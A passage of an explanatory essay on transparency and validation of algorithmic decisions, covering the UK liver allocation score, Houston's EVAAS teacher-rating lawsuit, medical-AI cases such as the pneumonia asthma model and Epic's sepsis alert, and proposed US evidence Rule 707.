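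A stay in hospital is unlikely to nearly halve the risk of death for someone waiting for a liver. The data may reflect something else, such as better care or faster transplants for inpatients. A lower predicted risk of death means a longer M1 and therefore a lower score, so being in hospital would have moved people down the list. On 23 May 2023, over seven months after the new estimates came into use, the transplant service set the effect of inpatient status to zero for patients without cancer.

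The population simulation did not reveal the error. In the real year, 66 inpatients received transplants, compared with 64 in the recommended simulation. The group compared many such characteristics and found few significant differences between the simulation and what had happened. An average can look normal when two errors offset each other or when a factor affects only a few patients. In this case, a doctor reading the list of multipliers had a better chance of catching the error than a statistician examining 1,194 simulated registrations.

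Neither would have prevented the error of September 2019, when the service updated its kidney and pancreas schemes and an unexpected, untested change also got into the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared on the lists of named candidates, and the service removed it eight days later. The published rules and the earlier simulations remained correct, but for those eight days they did not describe what the computer was doing. The right check here would be replication, which means running the same donor and patients through the old and new software and comparing the lists.

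### What the score should be for

The scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*. These aims can conflict. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the health service considered giving priority to the sickest people (need) or to those who would live longest with the new liver (utility), but chose those whose lives the transplant would lengthen most (benefit).

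Ranking our two patients by need puts the 65-year-old man first, because he can expect only 2.0 years without a transplant. Ranking by utility puts the woman first, because she can expect 4.8 years with the liver and he can expect 4.3. Ranking by benefit puts him first if benefit is measured over five years, and her first if it is measured over a lifetime. Someone could fully understand the formula and still reject the order it produces. A better explanation would clarify what people disagree about, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

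People can, however, object to the score's cancer predictions without objecting to its goal. Supporters of need and supporters of benefit both require a realistic estimate of how long a patient will live without a transplant, and neither group has reason to want a tumour to raise that estimate. The number of livers cancer patients should get would still be partly a question of fairness if the predictions were realistic, as the working group found.

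The age dispute combines the two. Someone who wants to maximise years of life can object that the five-year limit measures them poorly, while someone who wants to save the sickest first may accept the man's priority with or without the limit. The formula also has a fault that even its supporters may have missed. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. If M2 is roughly the same for everyone, subtracting M1 from it ranks people almost entirely by M1, which measures need. The service's complicated measure of benefit was therefore close to a measure of need. The original simulation had compared the full score with a rule based on need alone, so the information needed to detect this was probably available before 2018.

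The seven patient organisations want independent experts to review the calculation and the service to publish it in a form patients can understand, because the weight of each factor is unclear. They also want the service to reconsider the five-year limit, now that longer data exist, and to include quality of life, which would change the purpose of the score. They accept that the scheme has led to fewer deaths on the waiting list.

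An official review committee produced draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, supports most of them in its response, *NLOS*. The draft proposes a simpler score based on need, which would measure more than the risk of death and could include quality of life. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. Patients could calculate their own priority with a public tool and appeal against the result. The charity says the tool is necessary for appeals, which seems right, since a patient can hardly challenge a score she has never seen. But the tool would not show her who else is on the list, so she still could not work out whether she will get the next liver.

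PSC Support was also worried that the service had failed for more than five years to make adjustments it had already agreed. The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-authored the 2023 paper on the cancer predictions and sat on the working group that recommended the 2022 version.

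## Houston's teacher ratings: scores nobody could recalculate

The committee reviewing the UK's liver score wants patients to have a public tool for calculating their own priority. Teachers in Houston, Texas, had no such tool when their school district rated them with a secret formula and ended some of their contracts over low ratings. The teachers couldn't recalculate their scores, the district never tried, and an economist who had seen the program code tried but failed.

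Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System*, report that Houston's school district, the largest in Texas, paid about $500,000 a year for scores from EVAAS, a system sold by the software company SAS. At first the district used the scores to award bonuses. In spring 2011 it declined to renew 221 teachers' contracts, and some of its letters cited low EVAAS scores. Under a new appraisal system, students' results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014.

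In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, nine teachers and their union argued that this violated the US Constitution. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on their claims in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), which is also the best record of how the ratings worked.

### What earlier results do not predict

EVAAS is a *value-added* model, which means that it estimates how much a teacher contributed to her students' test results. SAS keeps its equations secret, but Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, set out the most basic model of this type. In simplified form, it is:

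Teacher's score = average of (actual result − predicted result)

The prediction comes mainly from each student's earlier results. Suppose students generally score 9 points plus 0.9 times what they scored last year. A student who had 50 last year is predicted to get 54. If she gets 52, she contributes −2 to her teacher's average. That average also includes the effects of anything besides teaching that made the students do better or worse than predicted, such as building work outside the exam room.

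EVAAS divided each score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, and the district sorted the results into five ratings. A result from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average growth, from −2 up to −1 meant "below", and less than −2 meant "well below". Suppose a teacher's average score is −1.99. If the standard error is 1, her result is −1.99 and she is rated "below". With a smaller class, the standard error might be 2.5. Her result would then be about −0.8, which counts as "no detectable difference", even though her students fell short by the same amount.

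In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and the school board set the cutoff for that rating at −2. Over three school years, between a fifth and about a quarter of the teachers rated ineffective left each year. The district maintained that it had dismissed nobody solely because of a low score, but four teachers had received letters that gave a lack of student progress or low value-added scores as the reason.

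### One laptop in a lawyer's office

The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores it received from SAS and paid nobody else to do so. It gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students whose results counted towards their scores. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information.

Jesse Rothstein, a Berkeley economist who served as an expert for the teachers, had much better access. NEPC's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS* reports that SAS let him view its code on a laptop in its lawyer's San Francisco office after months of negotiation. He still could not reproduce the scores, and said his information about the model was "far from sufficient". This account comes from Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the teachers' other expert witness,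 but the judge also relied on Rothstein's failure to reproduce the scores. That failure suggests that access to code is of limited use to someone who lacks the data and the many decisions needed to run it, though it doesn't prove that any score was wrong.

Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect the district to correct it promptly. The district explained in an FAQ that changing one teacher's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which "has the potential to change all other teachers' reports".

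The equation shows why. Suppose SAS corrects another teacher's data and, as a result, the 9 in the prediction becomes 9.02. The predicted scores for our invented teacher's students are now slightly higher, so her average drops from −1.99 to −2.01 and her rating from "below" to "well below", although her own data haven't changed.

The judge, Stephen Smith, called this "house-of-cards fragility" and wrote that one wrong score *could* alter every other score in the district. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, a book on the ethics of such systems, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) make the stronger claim that a mistake in one teacher's score affects all the others. Neither the district nor the judge said how large the changes would be. In a district with more than 200,000 students, one correction would probably change most scores by very little. But Smith's conclusion does not depend on the size of the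 change, because a teacher can't be sure her own score is right without checking the data behind everyone else's.

### The air traffic controllers' drug test

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a teacher's job counts as property while her contract runs. Under a 1970 appeals court decision, a school that wants to dismiss a teacher must give the reasons in enough detail "to enable him to show any error that may exist". The EU court in CK's case had a different purpose, which was to let her understand how a company had used her data. In principle, figures that only the teacher's expert understood could meet the Texas test.

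The closest precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. They could not have the samples retested because the samples had been destroyed. The controllers received a description of the laboratory's methods and could cross-examine its director, but the appeals court still overturned their dismissals. It held that due process required a chance to test the samples "on their own behalf". Smith agreed with the teachers that they needed the same chance. He thought their argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts still disagree about value-added scores.

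The district replied that the Constitution does not require that teachers be able to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". Smith pointed out that SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, and that an error of one hundredth could change a rating. The district also argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore the score. Smith found this impossible to believe, given the district's goal of removing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

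Smith accepted that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by forcing it to disclose its program. If the district can't give its teachers due process without disclosing the trade secrets, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the district's policy and leave the secrets alone. In CK's case, the EU court would instead let a judge inspect the secret and decide how much of it CK may see.

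### One claim out of four

The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when no important facts are in dispute. The table shows Smith's decision on each claim.

| Claim | What the teachers argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | They lacked the information to challenge dismissals based on low scores | The claim could go to trial |
| Substantive due process: rationality | The scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers | The district won |
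| Substantive due process: vagueness | The system did not tell teachers how to get better ratings | The district won |
| Equal protection | The district made supervisors bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores | The district won |

Smith was a magistrate judge in a federal trial court, so his ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it. He also had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the teachers. On their procedural rights claim, he found only that the district could not win without a trial. Rubel and colleagues write that the court found an infringement of those rights. Their misreading is understandable, because Smith wrote that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and little in the opinion suggests that a trial would have changed his mind.

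The two sides settled in October 2017 without a trial. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the restriction lasts as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores. The district can therefore still base dismissals on value-added scores that teachers can check.

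### Errors that a second calculation would catch

The kind of mistake that worried Smith occurred in the Washington, DC, school system. *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013) reports that a contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, miscalculated the value-added scores of 44 teachers for the 2012–13 school year, or 10% of all the teachers who had such scores. Half of the 44 received ratings that were too low, and the school system fired one teacher as a result. A school official quoted by Education Week (2013) blamed "a programming error".

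The method was public. Mathematica Policy Research's technical report *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year* describes how the company calculated that year's scores, including nine approved changes to the method. A published method gives other people a way to find a programmer's mistake. If a second team had written its own program from the report and run it on the same data, its scores for the 44 teachers would very probably have differed from Mathematica's.

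The other 22 teachers received ratings that were too high, and few people in their position would ask for a recalculation. A right to check one's own score would therefore tend to uncover only ratings that were too low. An audit by the district would find both kinds of error, but it might not satisfy Smith, since the controllers' case required that employees have a chance to run their own test.

### Pupils who seemed to grow taller

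In a footnote, Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, from the right data and with properly tested software. He separated this from the question of whether the score measured how good a teacher was. Replication can only help check accuracy in this narrow sense.

Bitler and colleagues applied common value-added models to data on more than 360,000 New York City pupils in fourth and fifth grade, but replaced test results with height. Teachers can't make children taller, yet in fourth grade a teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add about 0.65 inches. Measured in standard deviations among pupils, the apparent effect was 0.22 for height, compared with 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English. Anyone who reran these models on the same data would get the same absurd result, so being able to recalculate a score doesn't show that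 it measures a teacher's effect.

The likely cause is that something affected a whole class in one year and the models attributed it to the teacher. Teachers' apparent effects on height in one year had almost no relationship to their effects in another, whereas their effects on test results did persist to some extent. Models that separate lasting effects from passing ones correctly estimated no effect on height. But they need several years of data and can't detect a real improvement from one year to the next, which a district with annual appraisals wants to measure. The researchers did not test SAS's secret program, so their result is a reason for caution about this type of model but doesn't show whether Houston's scores had the same flaw.

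Some evidence also supports value-added scores. Bitler and colleagues cite a Los Angeles experiment that randomly assigned teachers to classes and found that their earlier scores generally predicted their students' results without bias. Rothstein himself agreed under questioning that EVAAS scores are correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. But when he ran a different value-added model on Houston's data, it ranked the teachers quite differently. This comparison is more informative about the method than a perfect replication would have been, because at least one of the rankings must be wrong about many teachers.

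A Tennessee case illustrates the same point with a simpler measure. The state rated teachers of untested subjects by the average performance of their whole school. Rubel and colleagues describe a physical education teacher, Teresa Wagner, who lost her bonus when her school's score fell from the best possible to the worst, though her own classroom ratings stayed excellent. Recalculating the school's average would not have helped her, since her complaint was that it had little to do with her work. She lost in court because the law requires only a rational connection between a policy and its goal. The judge's example of an irrational measure was a rating based on whether the local baseball team had a winning season, which any teacher could easily recalculate.

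In Houston, too, Smith allowed governments to use "blunt tools". A state court in New Mexico was stricter. It suspended all consequences of value-added scores for individual teachers until someone could prove that the system was reliable, valid and fair, according to Amrein-Beardsley in *New Mexico’s Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston’s Precedent-Setting Ruling*. This required validation, which a state could not provide by handing over its code.

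### Finding a mistake or learning what to change

A person facing dismissal arguably needs a way to find mistakes more than she needs to understand the model. The air traffic controllers needed the samples and another laboratory, but they did not need to know any chemistry. Similarly, if SAS had released its program and the data behind everyone's scores, an expert hired by the union could have told a Houston teacher whether her score was right without her having to follow the calculation.

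This is convincing for drug tests, where hardly anyone disputes the method and the main risk is a mix-up or a careless technician, but less so for value-added scores, where much of the dispute is about the method. A teacher has to know at least roughly what the model takes into account to object, as the Houston teachers did, that EVAAS is unfair to people who teach children still learning English. The argument also holds only if someone corrects the mistakes teachers find, and Houston had told its teachers not to expect that.

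A teacher who keeps her job also needs to decide what to do differently. SAS advertised "valuable diagnostic information" about teaching. But in a survey that Amrein-Beardsley and Collins cite, 55% of the Houston teachers received their reports only after the students had left. Of the teachers who had moved to another grade, 46% said their rating had switched between effective and ineffective. Some who won bonuses compared getting one to winning the lottery. The survey was unfinished, and Amrein-Beardsley had testified for dismissed teachers, so the percentages deserve some caution.

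Replicating their scores would not have told these teachers what to change. Our invented teacher could confirm her −1.99 and learn only that her students had scored about two points less than predicted. The model's inputs are test results, not anything she does in the classroom, so a counterfactual explanation would tell her only that her rating would have been higher if her students had done better, which she already knew.

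The teachers' vagueness claim was about this problem, and Smith rejected it. He held that the teachers had enough notice, even if the scores were unfair or prone to error, because they knew they could lose their jobs over low scores and had a general idea of how the system worked.

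## Medical AI: can clinical testing replace an explanation?

Patients take many medicines without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Some philosophers think doctors should be able to use opaque computer models in the same way. They argue that nobody has to explain a model's outputs if it has done well in clinical tests.

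The *Validation View* holds that a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output if the model has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. The rival *Explanation View* also requires a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced that output. Validation can involve checking the model's accuracy on cases not used to build it, but its strictest form is a *randomised controlled trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which patients get the new treatment or model-assisted care, then compare how the two groups fare.

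### From aspirin to algorithms

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits the philosopher Alex John London with first making the case for testing over explanation in medical AI, in 2019. London's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so explanations of why a treatment works are often missing or wrong.
2. Careful tests can show that a treatment works even if nobody can explain why.
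3. Doctors are therefore justified in using well-tested treatments without an explanation.
4. An accurate opaque model is like such a treatment.
5. So doctors are justified in using a well-tested model without an explanation, for the task that the tests covered.

Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing theories, meanwhile, have done harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, and only clinical trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each one should work.

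London also argues on moral grounds that if a readable model misses more tumours than an opaque one, using the readable model harms some patients. Rudin would answer that readable models are often just as accurate, but she made that claim about tables of meaningful data. Many medical systems work on images, and Grote notes that nearly all recent breakthroughs in medicine came from deep learning, which produces some of the most opaque models.

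Most critics accept that doctors may prescribe aspirin. But they doubt that a model is enough like aspirin for the comparison to hold, or that good average results give a doctor sufficient reason to act on the model's output for one patient.

### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque models using *reliabilism*, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who reads a good thermometer is justified in believing that it is 20 degrees outside, even if she doesn't know how thermometers work. *Computational reliabilism* extends this theory to computers. In Durán and Jongsma's example, medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program called dose-AI if the program gives trustworthy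 results most of the time.

They check whether it is reliable using four indicators that Durán and a colleague had earlier proposed for computer simulations. The last column applies them to dose-AI with invented examples.

| Indicator | What it involves | For dose-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data | Do its doses match worked examples and the results of past patients? |
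| Robustness analysis | Checking whether a result is an artefact of the model | Does the dose jump if someone rounds the patient's weight? |
| History of implementations | Looking at how well similar methods have worked before | Have other programs built this way given overdoses? |
| Expert knowledge | Relying on the judgement of specialists | Do cancer doctors find the doses sensible? |

None of these requires anyone to follow the program's calculations. Durán and Jongsma think post-hoc explanations are a poor alternative, because a second program that claims to explain the first may be just as opaque. A doctor who sees an appealing heat map of an X-ray still has no reason to believe that it reflects what the first program did. This is a good objection to explanations that come from a separate program, but it doesn't apply to a model short enough to read, because nobody needs a second program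 to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, accept that the list of indicators is neither complete nor in order of importance, and suggest that it could include a measure of the model's uncertainty. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, groups the indicators into technical performance, sound scientific practice, and acceptance by a community that debates and replicates results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds an indicator for teams of people and AI, based on how well the two complement each other.

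Durán, a leading defender of reliability, does not think that accuracy alone makes a model reliable. A neural network from 2016 sorted about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals and, by its makers' measure, was right about 95% of the time. Durán argues that the makers had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal on the basis of a face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to either. He would therefore reject some models that pass their accuracy tests, because he has background knowledge about what could explain the result.

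Grote finds computational reliabilism promising but too vague to use. It formally defines a reliable system as one that is more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable system that gets them by luck. Grote objects that a system only slightly better than a poor earlier model would then count as reliable. A hospital that wanted to buy dose-AI would need to know how many wrong doses are too many, and the four indicators don't set that limit.

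### How a model differs from a drug

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) replies to the comparison with aspirin by pointing out two differences. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many opaque models change as they receive new data. People also decide how a model works, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature.

A manufacturer can prevent the first kind of change by freezing the model, but the world around it will still change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear, the model correctly favours a diagnosis of serious cancer for patients whose postcode is near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model's diagnoses may lead to operations that patients don't need. This would be hard to notice, because a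 patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a patient whom surgery has saved. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials could reveal it.

A model's performance can drop when it moves to another hospital, just as it can over time. Grote describes a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. He argues that drug trials transfer better to ordinary practice, provided that the participants include all the relevant groups, although philosophers disagree about how far this is true. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to local doctors' conclusions. The American results were therefore a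 weak reason to trust Watson in those countries, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that it was wrong.

Supporters of the Validation View can accept all of this. London himself wants developers to test models on data from varied settings and to keep checking them after hospitals start using them. Supporters can reply that the factory and lighting examples show that models need more tests than drugs do, not that they need explanations.

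Nobody can retest a model after every change, so someone has to decide which changes matter. A hospital that knew its cancer model used postcodes would have a reason to check it when the factory closed. Grote cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on written markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Anyone who learned this could predict that the models would fail at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently, before they misdiagnosed anyone there. An explanation can help people decide what to test, even if it can't replace the test. Grote adds that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work elsewhere.

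Sometimes doctors need to know something much simpler than how a model works, such as how its terms are defined. Pierce and colleagues discuss models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A review of these models found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most were described as following the same international standard, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, the best predictor of the condition. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured weight, an estimate, or the ideal weight for someone of that age and sex. Even if a model is accurate when it gives a patient an 80% risk of kidney injury, a doctor can't do much with that figure without knowing how the model defines kidney injury.

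### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

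The researchers nevertheless decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. Another program in the project had produced readable rules, and according to one of them, people with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than the average patient. Without that treatment, they would have been in much greater danger. The neural networks were trained on the same data and had almost certainly learned the same pattern.

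In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution for each item of information and for a few pairs of items:

Risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₅₆(pair of items)

Each f is a curve or a small map that a doctor can look at. The contribution of age, for example, rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single items and 10 for pairs. The researchers built it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so readability did not reduce accuracy here.

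It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Testing could not have exposed this as a mistake, because the test patients came from the same dataset and their doctors had treated asthma the same way. An invented example with round numbers shows the problem.

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 with the usual care | 50 | 110 |
| Model's forecast | 50 | 110 |
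| Deaths per 1,000 if hospitals sent them home | 200 | 130 |

The model's forecasts are perfect on test data. But if a hospital uses them to decide whom to send home, it will send patients with asthma home first, and four times as many of them will die as the model predicted. Testing the model on a million more patients from the same hospitals would only make the researchers more confident in it.

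In the readable model, a doctor can see the asthma term and repair it. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They also found it suspicious that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients get help sooner, but wanted further investigation before changing anything. A reader needs enough medical knowledge to recognize a strange term, and the term doesn't show whether early treatment is the cause.

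London draws a different lesson from the case. He argues that the original model correctly predicted who is likely to die under standard care. The mistake would be to use it to predict who would be safe without that care, which nobody had tested. Caruana (2022) partly agrees, saying in lecture slides that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

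This reply seems right but incomplete. The project's purpose had always been to decide whom to admit, but people needed a readable rule to notice that their data were suited to a different question. A randomised trial of the neural network might also have revealed the fault, but some patients with asthma might have died in it. The odd result for hospital inpatients in the UK's liver model may have had a similar cause.

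### The sepsis alert that missed most patients

Testing has also exposed faults that hospitals had overlooked for years. Epic, a US medical-records software company, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although Epic kept its details secret and few independent studies had evaluated it. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83.

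In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of only 0.63. In the table, a stay counts as an alert if the patient's score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
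|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

In Michigan's test, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also found few patients whom the doctors had overlooked. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had both an alert and a delay in getting antibiotics. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before they use it. That is a fair point about Michigan's results, but in making it Epic conceded that its own figures did not apply everywhere.

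In 2022 Epic revised the model to depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, another Michigan study of the original model, published in 2024 by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, counted only the predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. On those predictions, the model did about as well as chance. Part of its apparent skill had come from using doctors' orders for tests and drugs as evidence, which helps explain why Epic made it less dependent on antibiotic orders.

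As with asthma, doctors' actions had affected the data and distorted what the model learned. This time researchers discovered the problem by testing, without a readable formula. But someone had to suspect that the model's predictions relied on the doctors' actions before it made sense to leave out the later predictions. A plain list of the model's inputs is a good place to find reasons for such a suspicion.

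### One alert and one patient

Suppose the Michigan figures hold for a hospital, and a doctor there gets an alert. She knows from validation that about one in eight patients with an alert has sepsis. That is useful, but she also knows things about her patient that may or may not be part of the score. If the patient's heart is beating fast because of a recent operation, the doctor would like to know whether the heartbeat triggered the alert. If it did, she can take the alert less seriously. If the score is based on a blood test she hasn't seen yet, she should probably take it more seriously. Without this information, she may count the same evidence twice or dismiss new evidence.

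Perhaps the best argument for the Explanation View is that doctors who can't understand a model's output can't rationally resolve a disagreement with it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) includes this worry in a list of ethical problems with opaque models. Supporters of testing can answer that drugs raise a similar problem because, as Grote points out, a trial measures a drug's average effect, and doctors still have to guess how it will affect a particular patient. But doctors can usually watch how a patient responds to a drug and adjust the dose or stop, whereas if they ignore a correct alert, they may not get a chance to fix the mistake.

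It is less certain that current explanations give doctors what they need. Many are *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Grote objects that they show clinicians where to look but not what to see. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. They also cite a more encouraging experiment, in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with highlighted images than with the model's output alone. Radiologists who saw the highlighting were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. An explanation that isn't faithful to the model may still help, but a hospital could only find this out by testing the explanations as well as the model.

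Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable output does not determine what a doctor should do. In their example, a model predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of an infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can believe the prediction, and a post-hoc explanation of it would not show which risk to take.

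Models that recommend treatments are more troublesome, because their recommendations may already contain such a choice. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch imagine an opaque system that advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. She can't tell whether its advice would change if it gave less weight to survival and more to avoiding major surgery. Véliz and colleagues worry that a recommendation about chemotherapy may likewise contain hidden judgements about pain and length of life. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is a lack of choice, not a lack of transparency. They propose that the system rank several treatments and give the risks of each. This is a sensible improvement, but the woman would still need to know whether the ranking was by survival, quality of life or something else. The developers can tell her that in one sentence, without explaining how the model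 arrived at its estimates.

Pierce and colleagues offer a compromise between the two views. They argue that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, while research into causes is needed because it leads to better medicine for future patients. This division works well for scurvy, since lemons cured sailors before anyone understood the chemistry, but it works badly for pneumonia, because the person who most needed someone to understand why asthma lowered the predicted risk was the next patient with asthma.

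Doctors may also overestimate how reliable a model is. Véliz and colleagues warn of this tendency, called automation complacency, and wonder whether transparency would offer some protection. Durán and Jongsma think that doctors, without having to become programmers, should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the data that went into it. This minimum is more than the Validation View strictly requires.

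### What regulators and trials ask for

US law treats explanation and testing partly as alternatives. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. If she can't, for example because the model is opaque, the software counts as a device, and its maker generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective.

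The FDA explains this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data they used to develop it and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing data. The FDA therefore regards both the logic and the test results as part of the basis that a doctor reviews. It does not expect a doctor to review that basis in an emergency, and treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alert, as a device. Software that analyses medical images is also a device, however well its recommendations are explained.

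The exemption relies heavily on the doctor who reviews the program's advice. A program that showed doctors a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia might well meet the condition, since any doctor could review that rule in seconds. Patients would be safe only if the doctor noticed what was wrong with it. Devices do not always get thorough testing either. Most AI devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to an existing product, and their makers often don't have to run a randomised trial.

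Such trials are becoming more common, and one of the largest took place in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. The software marked suspicious areas on mammograms and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Full results from more than 105,000 women appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Between that screening and the next, 1.55 in 1,000 women screened with AI developed breast cancer, compared with 1.76 in 1,000 women screened in the usual way by two radiologists. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that screening with AI was no worse.

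This is good evidence for using the software in Swedish screening, and it covers the radiologists who worked with the software as well. A clinic with different scanners, or a later version of the software, would need new evidence. If the software marks a spot on one woman's mammogram, the trial doesn't show whether she has cancer. Doctors can find out without an explanation of the mark by examining her again and taking a tissue sample. A patient sent home because of the pneumonia model's prediction would have had no such check.

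## Proposed US evidence rule 707: unexplained machine output in court

Since 2023, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts has been considering what a judge should do with a computer's conclusion when no expert testifies to defend it. In a draft note to its proposed Rule 707, the committee provisionally concludes that good test results can sometimes make up for a missing explanation. Philosophers of medicine are divided on whether they can.

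In federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any computer program they rely on. But a party might present a program's output through someone who isn't an expert. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, quotes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

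### The four reliability tests

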